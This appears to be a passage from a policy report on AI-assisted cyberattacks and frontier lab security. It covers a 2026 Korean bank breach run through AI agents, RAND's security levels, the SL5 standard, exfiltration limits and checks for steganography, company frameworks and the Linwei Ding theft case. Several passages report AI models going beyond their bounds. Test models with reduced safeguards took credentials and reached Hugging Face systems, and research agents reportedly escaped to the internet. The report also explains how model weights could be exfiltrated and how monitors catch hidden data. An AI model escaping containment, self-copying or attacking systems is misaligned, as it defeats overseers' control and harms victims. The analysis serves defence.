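The same report calls South Korea "an early warning". Intruders broke into several of the country's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, and the incidents came to light on 30 September. A week later, the American security company CrowdStrike published the technical account that most later reports draw on, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

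CrowdStrike traced the attacks to the attacker's own servers, where the attacker had left directories open to anyone, including records of AI sessions. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), these records show that the attacker relied on ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program in which AI agents test a system's security by trying to break in. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in other sessions, and asked Claude to help find groups that might buy the stolen data.

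V4.1-Flash had been out for less than three weeks when the breaches came to light. In 2025 a state-sponsored group had built its own control program around a closed model, but a year later an attacker could download both a control program and a model.

The attacker apparently had relatively little skill. When Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what the AI had enabled the attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." Meyers also blamed the victims for "no security and poor hygiene" on the systems concerned. The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a service where brokers check on loan applications, rather than through the core banking platforms.

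The attacker's identity is still uncertain. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that in one session the user asked for help with a CV and gave an age of 26, after entering a birth date that would make them 19. Police were still considering both a lone individual and an organised group.

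The scale is also hard to establish, because the counts kept rising and came to include more than this campaign. On 6 October, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people were affected. A week later, the Financial Services Commission, the Korean regulator, counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records. By 5 November the count had reached 37 firms, more than 470,000 records and about 1 billion won (745,000 dollars) in stolen money, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The November figures cover all data leaks at financial companies since 30 September, so they do not measure what AI agents did.

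Smalley calls the breaches the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That claim may be slightly too strong, since the 2025 campaign also had financial targets, but the Korean case is much better documented. Unlike tests, it involved real organisations and real losses, and the evidence includes the attacker's own session records.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

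Sceptics can cite the Korean case as easily as the committees can, because a bank that had secured its broker portal would probably have withstood the attack, whether or not the attackers used AI. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same point about earlier campaigns, which exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services that should not have been reachable. In their view, AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".

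This is excellent advice for a bank, but it is less reassuring as a forecast for a country. Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). An attacker who picked thirty of these firms at random, the same number that GTG-1002 targeted, could expect about seven to have deficiencies. At the NCSC's price of £65 an attempt, trying all 555 once would cost about £36,000. Not every deficiency lets an intruder in, and a real campaign has other costs. But when attempts were expensive, a badly secured firm could hope that nobody would try to attack it. Cheap attempts remove most of that protection, even if the AI never does anything a competent human could not.

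The claim that sound hygiene keeps AI out also looks weaker than it did. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patching cannot protect against a flaw that nobody has reported. Woodward and Rogoyski rightly object to the claim, made by much of the press, that the models had "gone rogue", because people had disabled the safeguards and failed to contain the test. That objection is about blame and does not change what the models did. Since then, AISI has reported that two of OpenAI's newer models broke into a simulated network with no planted way in.

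A more lasting objection to the simulations is that they have no defenders. If the models' activity remains as noisy as the NCSC found it in March, a bank with people watching its network should catch many of these attacks before they finish. The institutes' ranges are a poor model of such a bank, though a fairly good one of a neglected broker portal.

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They have the source code and can search it before release, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. Anthropic argues for these reasons that the technology will benefit defenders more in the long run, but concedes that attackers may do better during the transition. Zhipu also presented GLM-5.3 as helpful to defenders.

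How long the transition lasts depends mostly on how quickly flaws are repaired. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A model can find a flaw overnight, but a maintainer then has to confirm it and write a repair. Thousands of organisations have to install that repair on systems they are afraid to interrupt, and an attacker can exploit the flaw at any organisation that has not yet done so.

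Defenders also have to be allowed to use the models. South Korean rules on network separation limit how far financial firms can connect their internal systems to outside services, including AI. Lee reports that the authorities had been discussing a cybersecurity exemption since June and were still considering it when the attacks came. The regulator's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, told parliament there was "no choice but to use AI" in defence, and admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

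On present evidence, AI favours attackers against organisations that neglect their systems, and defenders where a capable maintainer gets a strong model early and can install fixes quickly. Attackers probably have the advantage for now because many organisations neglect their systems.

### Biological and military uses

Testers can let a model carry out a complete cyberattack on a simulated company and see whether it works. They can't do the equivalent with a pathogen, so for biological weapons they mostly measure what a model knows and which questions it refuses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, describes the model's safeguards as mixed, with weak blocking of sensitive biology questions. This measures the model's willingness to answer, but not whether a novice could use the answers, which depends on laboratory skill, materials and luck. The case for precaution rests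 on how bad the worst outcome would be, since there is no biological counterpart to the attacker's records from Korea.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that successive models have consistently improved at simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. The open-weight models that the team tested typically ranked between Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos class. The company has also caught people misusing AI for surveillance and for work on conventional weapons, so there is real demand for these uses. But even if a model does well on a simulated design task, someone still has to build, test and supply the weapon. Stealing customer records requires none of those steps, which helps explain why governments have built their rules for frontier models mainly around cyber capability.

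## What lab security protects, and against whom

*Lab security* means protecting what an AI developer owns and runs from theft, tampering and sabotage. A developer whose model can carry out most of a cyberattack has to expect that intelligence services and criminals will want it, and that some of them will try to take it. The developer has four kinds of asset to protect:

- Model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its filters and without the developer watching.
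- Algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train better models.
- Training data. Much of it is public or on sale to others, so it is only partly secret. But someone who slips material into it can influence what the model learns.
- Chips and the buildings that house them. An intruder there may be able to reach the weights, or simply stop the work.

Security engineers also distinguish three aims. *Confidentiality* means that nobody reads or copies an asset without permission, *integrity* means that nobody alters it without permission, and *availability* means that it works when its owner needs it. A spy who copies a model's weights and changes nothing breaches only confidentiality. A saboteur who plants training examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears breaches its integrity. Someone who cuts the cooling to a data centre halfway through a training run attacks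 availability.

A developer may need one of these without another. Moonshot gave up secrecy when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its users still need to know that the file they download is the one Moonshot made. A state that has fallen behind may care more about slowing a rival than about getting a copy of its model.

Data centres are the hardest of these assets to fix later. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* on the threats to these buildings and the gaps in their protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and sometimes the only way. It also argues that companies will tend to spend too little on security because some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and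 on competitors.

### RAND's framework for model weights

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND covered only the theft of weights, partly because a thief can use them easily. Weights are also easier to defend than a model's design. Terabytes of numbers are hard to smuggle out and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorise the design.

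RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government officials and security staff from AI companies, about how someone might gain access to the weights. They listed a technique, or *attack vector*, if they found a real attack that had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

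| Category | Vectors | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploit a software flaw, such as a "zero-day" that the software's maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Trick an employee into giving up a password, or find one that somebody left exposed |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Break the login system itself, for example through a deliberately weakened encryption method |
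| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Find a second copy of the weights with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Corrupt the machine-learning software that the developer uses |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tap a cable, or pick up the signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Plant a device, slip past the guards or, at the extreme, seize the building by force |
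| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tamper with equipment, code or services that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an agent hired |

AI-specific attacks include distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that American agencies accused China-based companies of distillation in September 2026.

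Many of the 38 attack vectors are ordinary. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. RAND's experts scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. By their scores, eight are probably infeasible for everyone except state services, and a security team with a purely commercial background may never have encountered them.

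A real operation combines several attack vectors. Each category of vector can offer a separate route to the weights, so a strong defence in one does not make up for a weak defence in another. For example, excellent encryption achieves little if somebody has left an unencrypted copy of the weights on a test server.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed to stop each class. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also implemented all the measures for SL1 to SL3.

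| Level | Who it should stop | Resources of one such operation | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with more than a password; records of who uses the weights; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encrypted transfers; security reviews by outsiders |
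| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; two people to approve sensitive code; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Weights on physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; a security team of about 100; four independent layers |
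| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network or in sealed, purpose-built devices; armed guards; nobody alone with the system; eight independent layers |

States can do more than these budgets suggest. The OC4 budget of $10 million for a hundred people over a year is $100,000 each, roughly a salary. RAND points out that a state has already paid for its infrastructure and its stock of software flaws, so one more operation costs it comparatively little. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. A hundred at full budget would cost about $1 billion, and the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. One OC5 operation could cost as much as a hundred OC4 operations, which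 helps explain why even the strongest states run only a handful.

An *independent layer* is a defence that should hold even if all the others have failed completely. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers doubles at each step from SL3 because a state may have several zero-days at once. For example, if an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop three in four attempts, and eight would stop all but one in 256. Real layers are rarely so independent, because the same administrators and suppliers are often responsible for several of them.

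The definitions also provide weaker assurance than they might appear to. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart "most" OC4 operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the worst operations. A state that wants a model badly enough will try more than once. If an SL4 system stops nine in ten operations, a developer that faces ten independent ones still has about a 65 per cent chance of losing its weights (1 − 0.9^10).

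None of the classes is tied to a country. RAND's evidence on the scale of state hacking includes 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011 and an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A Chinese developer could use the same table with American agencies in the bottom two rows. RAND does assume that the hostile state is foreign. Companies would have a much harder time than the levels imply if their own country's intelligence services were willing to operate against domestic targets.

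RAND describes the lists as benchmarks, not a standard that a company can pass. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about nearly everything at the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are best read as informed guesses, because hardly anyone outside the intelligence services has seen an OC5 operation succeed or fail. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. Security reviews have since placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

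The experts did agree on *confidential computing*. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts them in a sealed part of the processor that runs only approved code and that the machine's operator cannot look into. It would be particularly useful to a developer that rents its chips. Anthropic describes three parties to such an arrangement. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, the customer wants to hide the questions and answers, and the cloud company wants to assure both that it can see neither.

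Confidential computing was immature in 2024, and gaps remain. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth among the most important work in AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which no company can supply for itself.

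### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

RAND returned to the subject with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for algorithmic insights. The paper uses the term for better training methods as well as for ways to refine a finished model and run it more cheaply.

Knowing better methods reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as many chips (2^(12/8)) to keep up. Stolen insights could therefore partly make up for chips blocked by export controls. This figure probably overstates what a thief would gain from any one company, because researchers published many of the methods behind it.

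Stolen weights and stolen insights about training are useful to different people. A criminal gang can run a stolen model the same day, but it can do nothing with a training recipe except perhaps sell it. A well-funded laboratory can use the recipe in every model it builds afterward, so the most valuable insights attract the attackers who are hardest to stop.

Insights are also easier to steal than model weights because they are so much smaller. A thief has to move terabytes to steal a frontier model, while the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call. Everyone who works with an insight knows it, so it can't be confined to a few guarded servers as weights can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't rely on securing a few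 large items.

The new list of attack vectors reflects this. It has 44 vectors in the same nine categories as in 2024, and six of the vectors are specific to insights, such as reading over somebody's shoulder or drawing an employee out in conversation. The four categories that cover ordinary hacking shrank from 15 vectors to 10. Human intelligence grew from five to seven, and access to data and networks, which includes eavesdropping and surveillance, grew from three to nine. These counts depend somewhat on how one divides the techniques, but the twenty experts RAND consulted also put human intelligence at the top of their concerns. They thought even amateurs could exploit several of the weaknesses, including exposed passwords and former employees who talk.

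The developer's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can search all of the company's code may show a secret method to someone not authorized to see it.

The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing the knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. The framework has its own five levels, and the divisions become stricter with each:

- At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it.
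- The third introduces formal compartments, labels on documents and a ban on personal devices for AI research.
- At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff have to follow strict travel rules and report relationships.
- At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or take the work home, and staff may have to live on site.

AI researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different projects, and the fifth level would prevent much of that. The experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth it: those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofed rooms and radio shielding, while those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, which might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights at level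 two. Some insights also lose their value within weeks, when somebody else discovers them, so there is little point in protecting those heavily.

### The SL5 standard

RAND described what SL5 should achieve but left much of the engineering unspecified. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has started to work out that engineering with help from security engineers at AI companies. It published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The group also plans to prototype new security measures, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the American think tank that hosts the group.

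The draft assumes the same attacker as RAND's strongest category, with 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion, but has a broader scope: it covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and research code and training data as well as weights. It also treats a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the lab's systems, as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against such a model to a later version.

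The task force does not expect AI companies to adopt all this now. It wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore contains only the requirements that take years to prepare:

- Buildings. Rooms must meet standards that the US government sets for handling its most secret intelligence, with shielding against stray signals and no wireless devices.
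- Chips. AI chips must keep the weights encrypted from the computer around them and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection. Chip companies need years to add such features, so a developer has to ask while the next chip is still on the drawing board.
- Staff. The draft sets up five tiers of vetting. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must always be present.
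- Suppliers. Developers must keep track of every supplier and inspect critical hardware. They must also hold all outside data in a separate area until someone or something has screened it for hidden attacks.

The protected network has no connection to the internet. It contains smaller zones called *weight enclaves*, each in a single building, which hold the weights and run only code the developer has tested and signed. Researchers can still try out experimental code elsewhere on the network, where it cannot access the weights.

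The obvious objection to SL5 is that a company cannot sell access to a model on a network that customers cannot reach. Thiergart and colleagues reply that SL5 is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research. At that point, they argue, more of a model's value would come from its work inside the company than from serving customers. They may be right, but this means the standard suits models kept for internal use much better than the models that earn the company revenue today.

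The draft standard leaves three problems open. A private company cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can and, according to the draft, may need official help. Nobody can reliably detect attacks that a skilled adversary hides in training data. If the task force decides that long-distance links cannot be made safe, companies will have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

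### Secure inference data centres

Some of these difficulties disappear if a facility only has to run a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for this. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separate parts and join them with *data diodes*, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. An intruder who got into the receiving part could not send anything back along the same link. Engineers would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components do what their specifications say.

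RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build such a centre today. In 2024 its conclusion was markedly different, probably mostly because the task it considered then was broader. Researchers need to change their code every day and look inside the model, but a centre used only to answer questions can run fixed software with very few features, which leaves less to attack. The design also limits connectivity and allows little physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit a company with millions of customers.

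### An illustration: how long a stolen copy takes to leave

Even an isolated facility has to send out answers, and a thief who controls its computers could try to send the weights out by the same route. Both RAND's SL4 and the SL5 standard therefore use hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying all of it takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but about 11.6 days if the only outbound connection carries one megabyte a second.

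The limit does not depend on software, so even an intruder who controls every program in the building cannot send data faster than the cable can carry it. This slows the theft and gives defenders more time to notice. Because text is compact, a limit low enough to seriously hinder a thief can still leave ample capacity for customers. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabyte a second would serve about 5,000 people at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second.

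A thief who waited 11.6 days for a copy would still have something worth stealing, because open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to about 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. At that rate the copy would take twenty years, and the model would be obsolete by then. But for a one-terabyte model, the limit allows only 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is enough for about eight customers. A commercial service would therefore need many separate installations, each with its own limit, and a thief who controlled enough of them could take a different piece of the weights from each. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about this measure, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

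At SL5, RAND would let no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network by any means. At that rate, a full copy of this model would take twenty months. That is looser than the SL4 limit for this model, but at SL5 several people must review and approve whatever leaves.

No limit on outgoing data is enough on its own. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression shortens the time a thief needs to transfer stolen weights. RAND advises defenders to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the transfer time from 11.6 days to 28 hours. Such a limit also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive or sharing an insight that fits in one sentence. Limiting outgoing data works only while the model is far larger than the answers it has to send, so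 it would fail if small models acquired dangerous abilities.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who sent raw weights through a chat service would be easy to spot, because customers do not usually receive long strings of numbers. A subtler method is *steganography*, which hides data inside normal-looking text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect it by comparing the answers a server sends with the answers the model should have given.

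This is possible because a language model's choice of words is less random than it appears. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software then picks one using a pseudorandom number generated from a starting value called a *seed*. Somebody who knows the question, the weights and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. To hide a message, a thief has to change some of the tokens, and those will not match the recalculated ones.

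Honest servers also produce a few mismatches, because different chips round their calculations slightly differently. The checking program therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token and flags those that rounding cannot plausibly explain. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied, which leaves room for very little.

Rinberg and colleagues tried this on open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a hidden message could take up less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data, which would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200. They calculate that a one-terabyte model behind a service sending out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days to steal instead of one. If the same factor applied to the illustration above, the 11.6 days would become more than six years, without a tighter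 limit on customers. Checking takes less computation than answering, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. Checking also catches ordinary server faults, so a company has a reason to do it even if no one tries to steal the model.

Frontier models are many times larger than the ones in these tests, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on them. The method also covers only one route by which weights could leave, and it detects only a server that sends something other than what the model would have generated. If the model itself had learned to reveal its weights, the check would not detect it. The checking computer also needs a copy of the weights, which the developer must then guard.

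## How well developers are protected now and what more would cost

AI companies describe their security mainly in *safety frameworks*, published policies on how they will handle the most serious risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But companies choose much of what their frameworks promise, so a company that promises little is hard to fine.

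### What the companies promise

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and uses controls such as detailed logs and approval by more than one person. It also says it aligns its security programme with ISO 27001 and related international standards, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check whether controls worked over a period of months. Software companies that hold customer data commonly do the same. These standards help show that a company manages its security systematically, but they do not test whether it could keep out an intelligence service.

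OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy from April 2025, ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

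Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 it put its ASL-3 security standard into effect when it released Claude Opus 4. The measures included two-person approval for access to model weights and early limits on how fast data could leave. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically. Shortly before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its scope. The company has since rewritten the policy.

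Google DeepMind states its security goals in terms of RAND's security levels (SLs). Nevo's mid-2025 proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates or dishonest employees. Google's framework at the time recommended up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

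xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to restrict a high-risk model to a small group of experts and to protect it against hacking. For the most dangerous category, Meta limited its promise of protection to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". None of this matters for the weights of models that Meta publishes, such as Muse Spark Open.

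Most of these promises cover attacks by criminals but not by a determined state. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent. The scores cover all of risk management, not just security. The study's main criticism, which also applies to security, is that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

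The companies have a reasonable defence, since a detailed public account of their security would help attackers. Confidential audits could avoid this risk. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked audit methods seventh in importance for AI security. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

### What outsiders estimate

Outside estimates are few and quickly go out of date. Nevo, who had worked on RAND's 2024 report, wrote in mid-2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. The security reviews that EconoTimes reported in 2026 rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three.

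These two companies are therefore roughly as secure as their published commitments suggest. "Just below" means that they may not be protected even against criminal syndicates. If RAND's levels are a fair guide, a leading cyber power that aimed a few standard operations at either company would probably succeed.

### The Linwei Ding case

Google lost valuable secrets to someone much less capable than a state. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors told the jury he copied the documents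 into Apple's Notes app and turned them into PDFs before uploading them. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

The documents described the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, including its specialised AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case concerned this infrastructure rather than model weights.

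Ding meant to use them in business. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the "international level" in computing infrastructure.

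The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts each of trade-secret theft and economic espionage after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

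On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdicts, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Neither a connection to a company in China nor an application to a talent programme was enough to prove this.

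On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding was also fined, but Miller gives the amount as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count had carried up to ten years in prison. Both sides have appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, and Ding is challenging the conviction.

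On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on five businesses connected to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake), and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said that China's progress in AI came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

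Whether Ding was working for a state matters little to a security team, because Google lost the documents either way. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is worrying, because such an effort still got 2,000 pages out over about eleven months. Google detected and reported the copying only after the files had gone. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped much. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, which a link of one megabyte a second carries in under four minutes.

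### Other incidents

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology the previous year. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that someone had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer site, and exported names and email addresses of API customers. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving to join OpenAI. The allegation is not proof, but it illustrates how a dishonest employee could also benefit a domestic competitor.

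Known thefts are a poor sample of all thefts. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never learn of a skilful theft, and a company that does learn of one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The public record therefore probably overrepresents clumsy insiders relative to professional spies.

Developers now also have to contain the models themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that this was the second such pause and that earlier improvements had proved insufficient. OpenAI now trains these models offline and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order,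 according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training offline also makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out.

### What stronger security would cost a developer

RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about a hundred people. At $500,000 each, their salaries would total $50 million a year, which is affordable compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop. The larger costs are in research, hiring and sales.

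Dividing research into compartments slows it down. If strict compartments made a laboratory's progress a quarter slower, it would do nine months' work in a year and lose three months to its rivals. That is about the whole lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight ones. A theft could wipe out the same lead overnight, but it might never happen, whereas the slowdown is certain. A laboratory that expects a theft should accept the compartments, but one that thinks its ideas will leak anyway, through papers and departing staff, has much less reason to.

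Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. This makes sense for hardware and buildings, but it works less well for restricting which researchers can see what, because they will still know what they learned before the restrictions began.

Vetting raises a different problem, because American AI depends on immigrants. MacroPolo, a research project on China's economy, found that people who took their first degree in China made up 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with an American first degree. A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, so a rule that only cleared staff may work with model weights would exclude many of the people who built them, including Canadians and Britons. Some would take their skills to a competitor, possibly in China. The Justice Department ended an earlier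 effort against economic espionage, the "China Initiative", in 2022, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics complained that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent.

Even a good screening test would mostly flag innocent people, because thieves are rare. In a company with 3,000 employees, three of whom would steal, a test that catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag about 150 honest people and two or three thieves. Fewer than one in fifty of those flagged would be a thief. A positive result might justify looking more closely at an employee, but it would hardly justify dismissing them.

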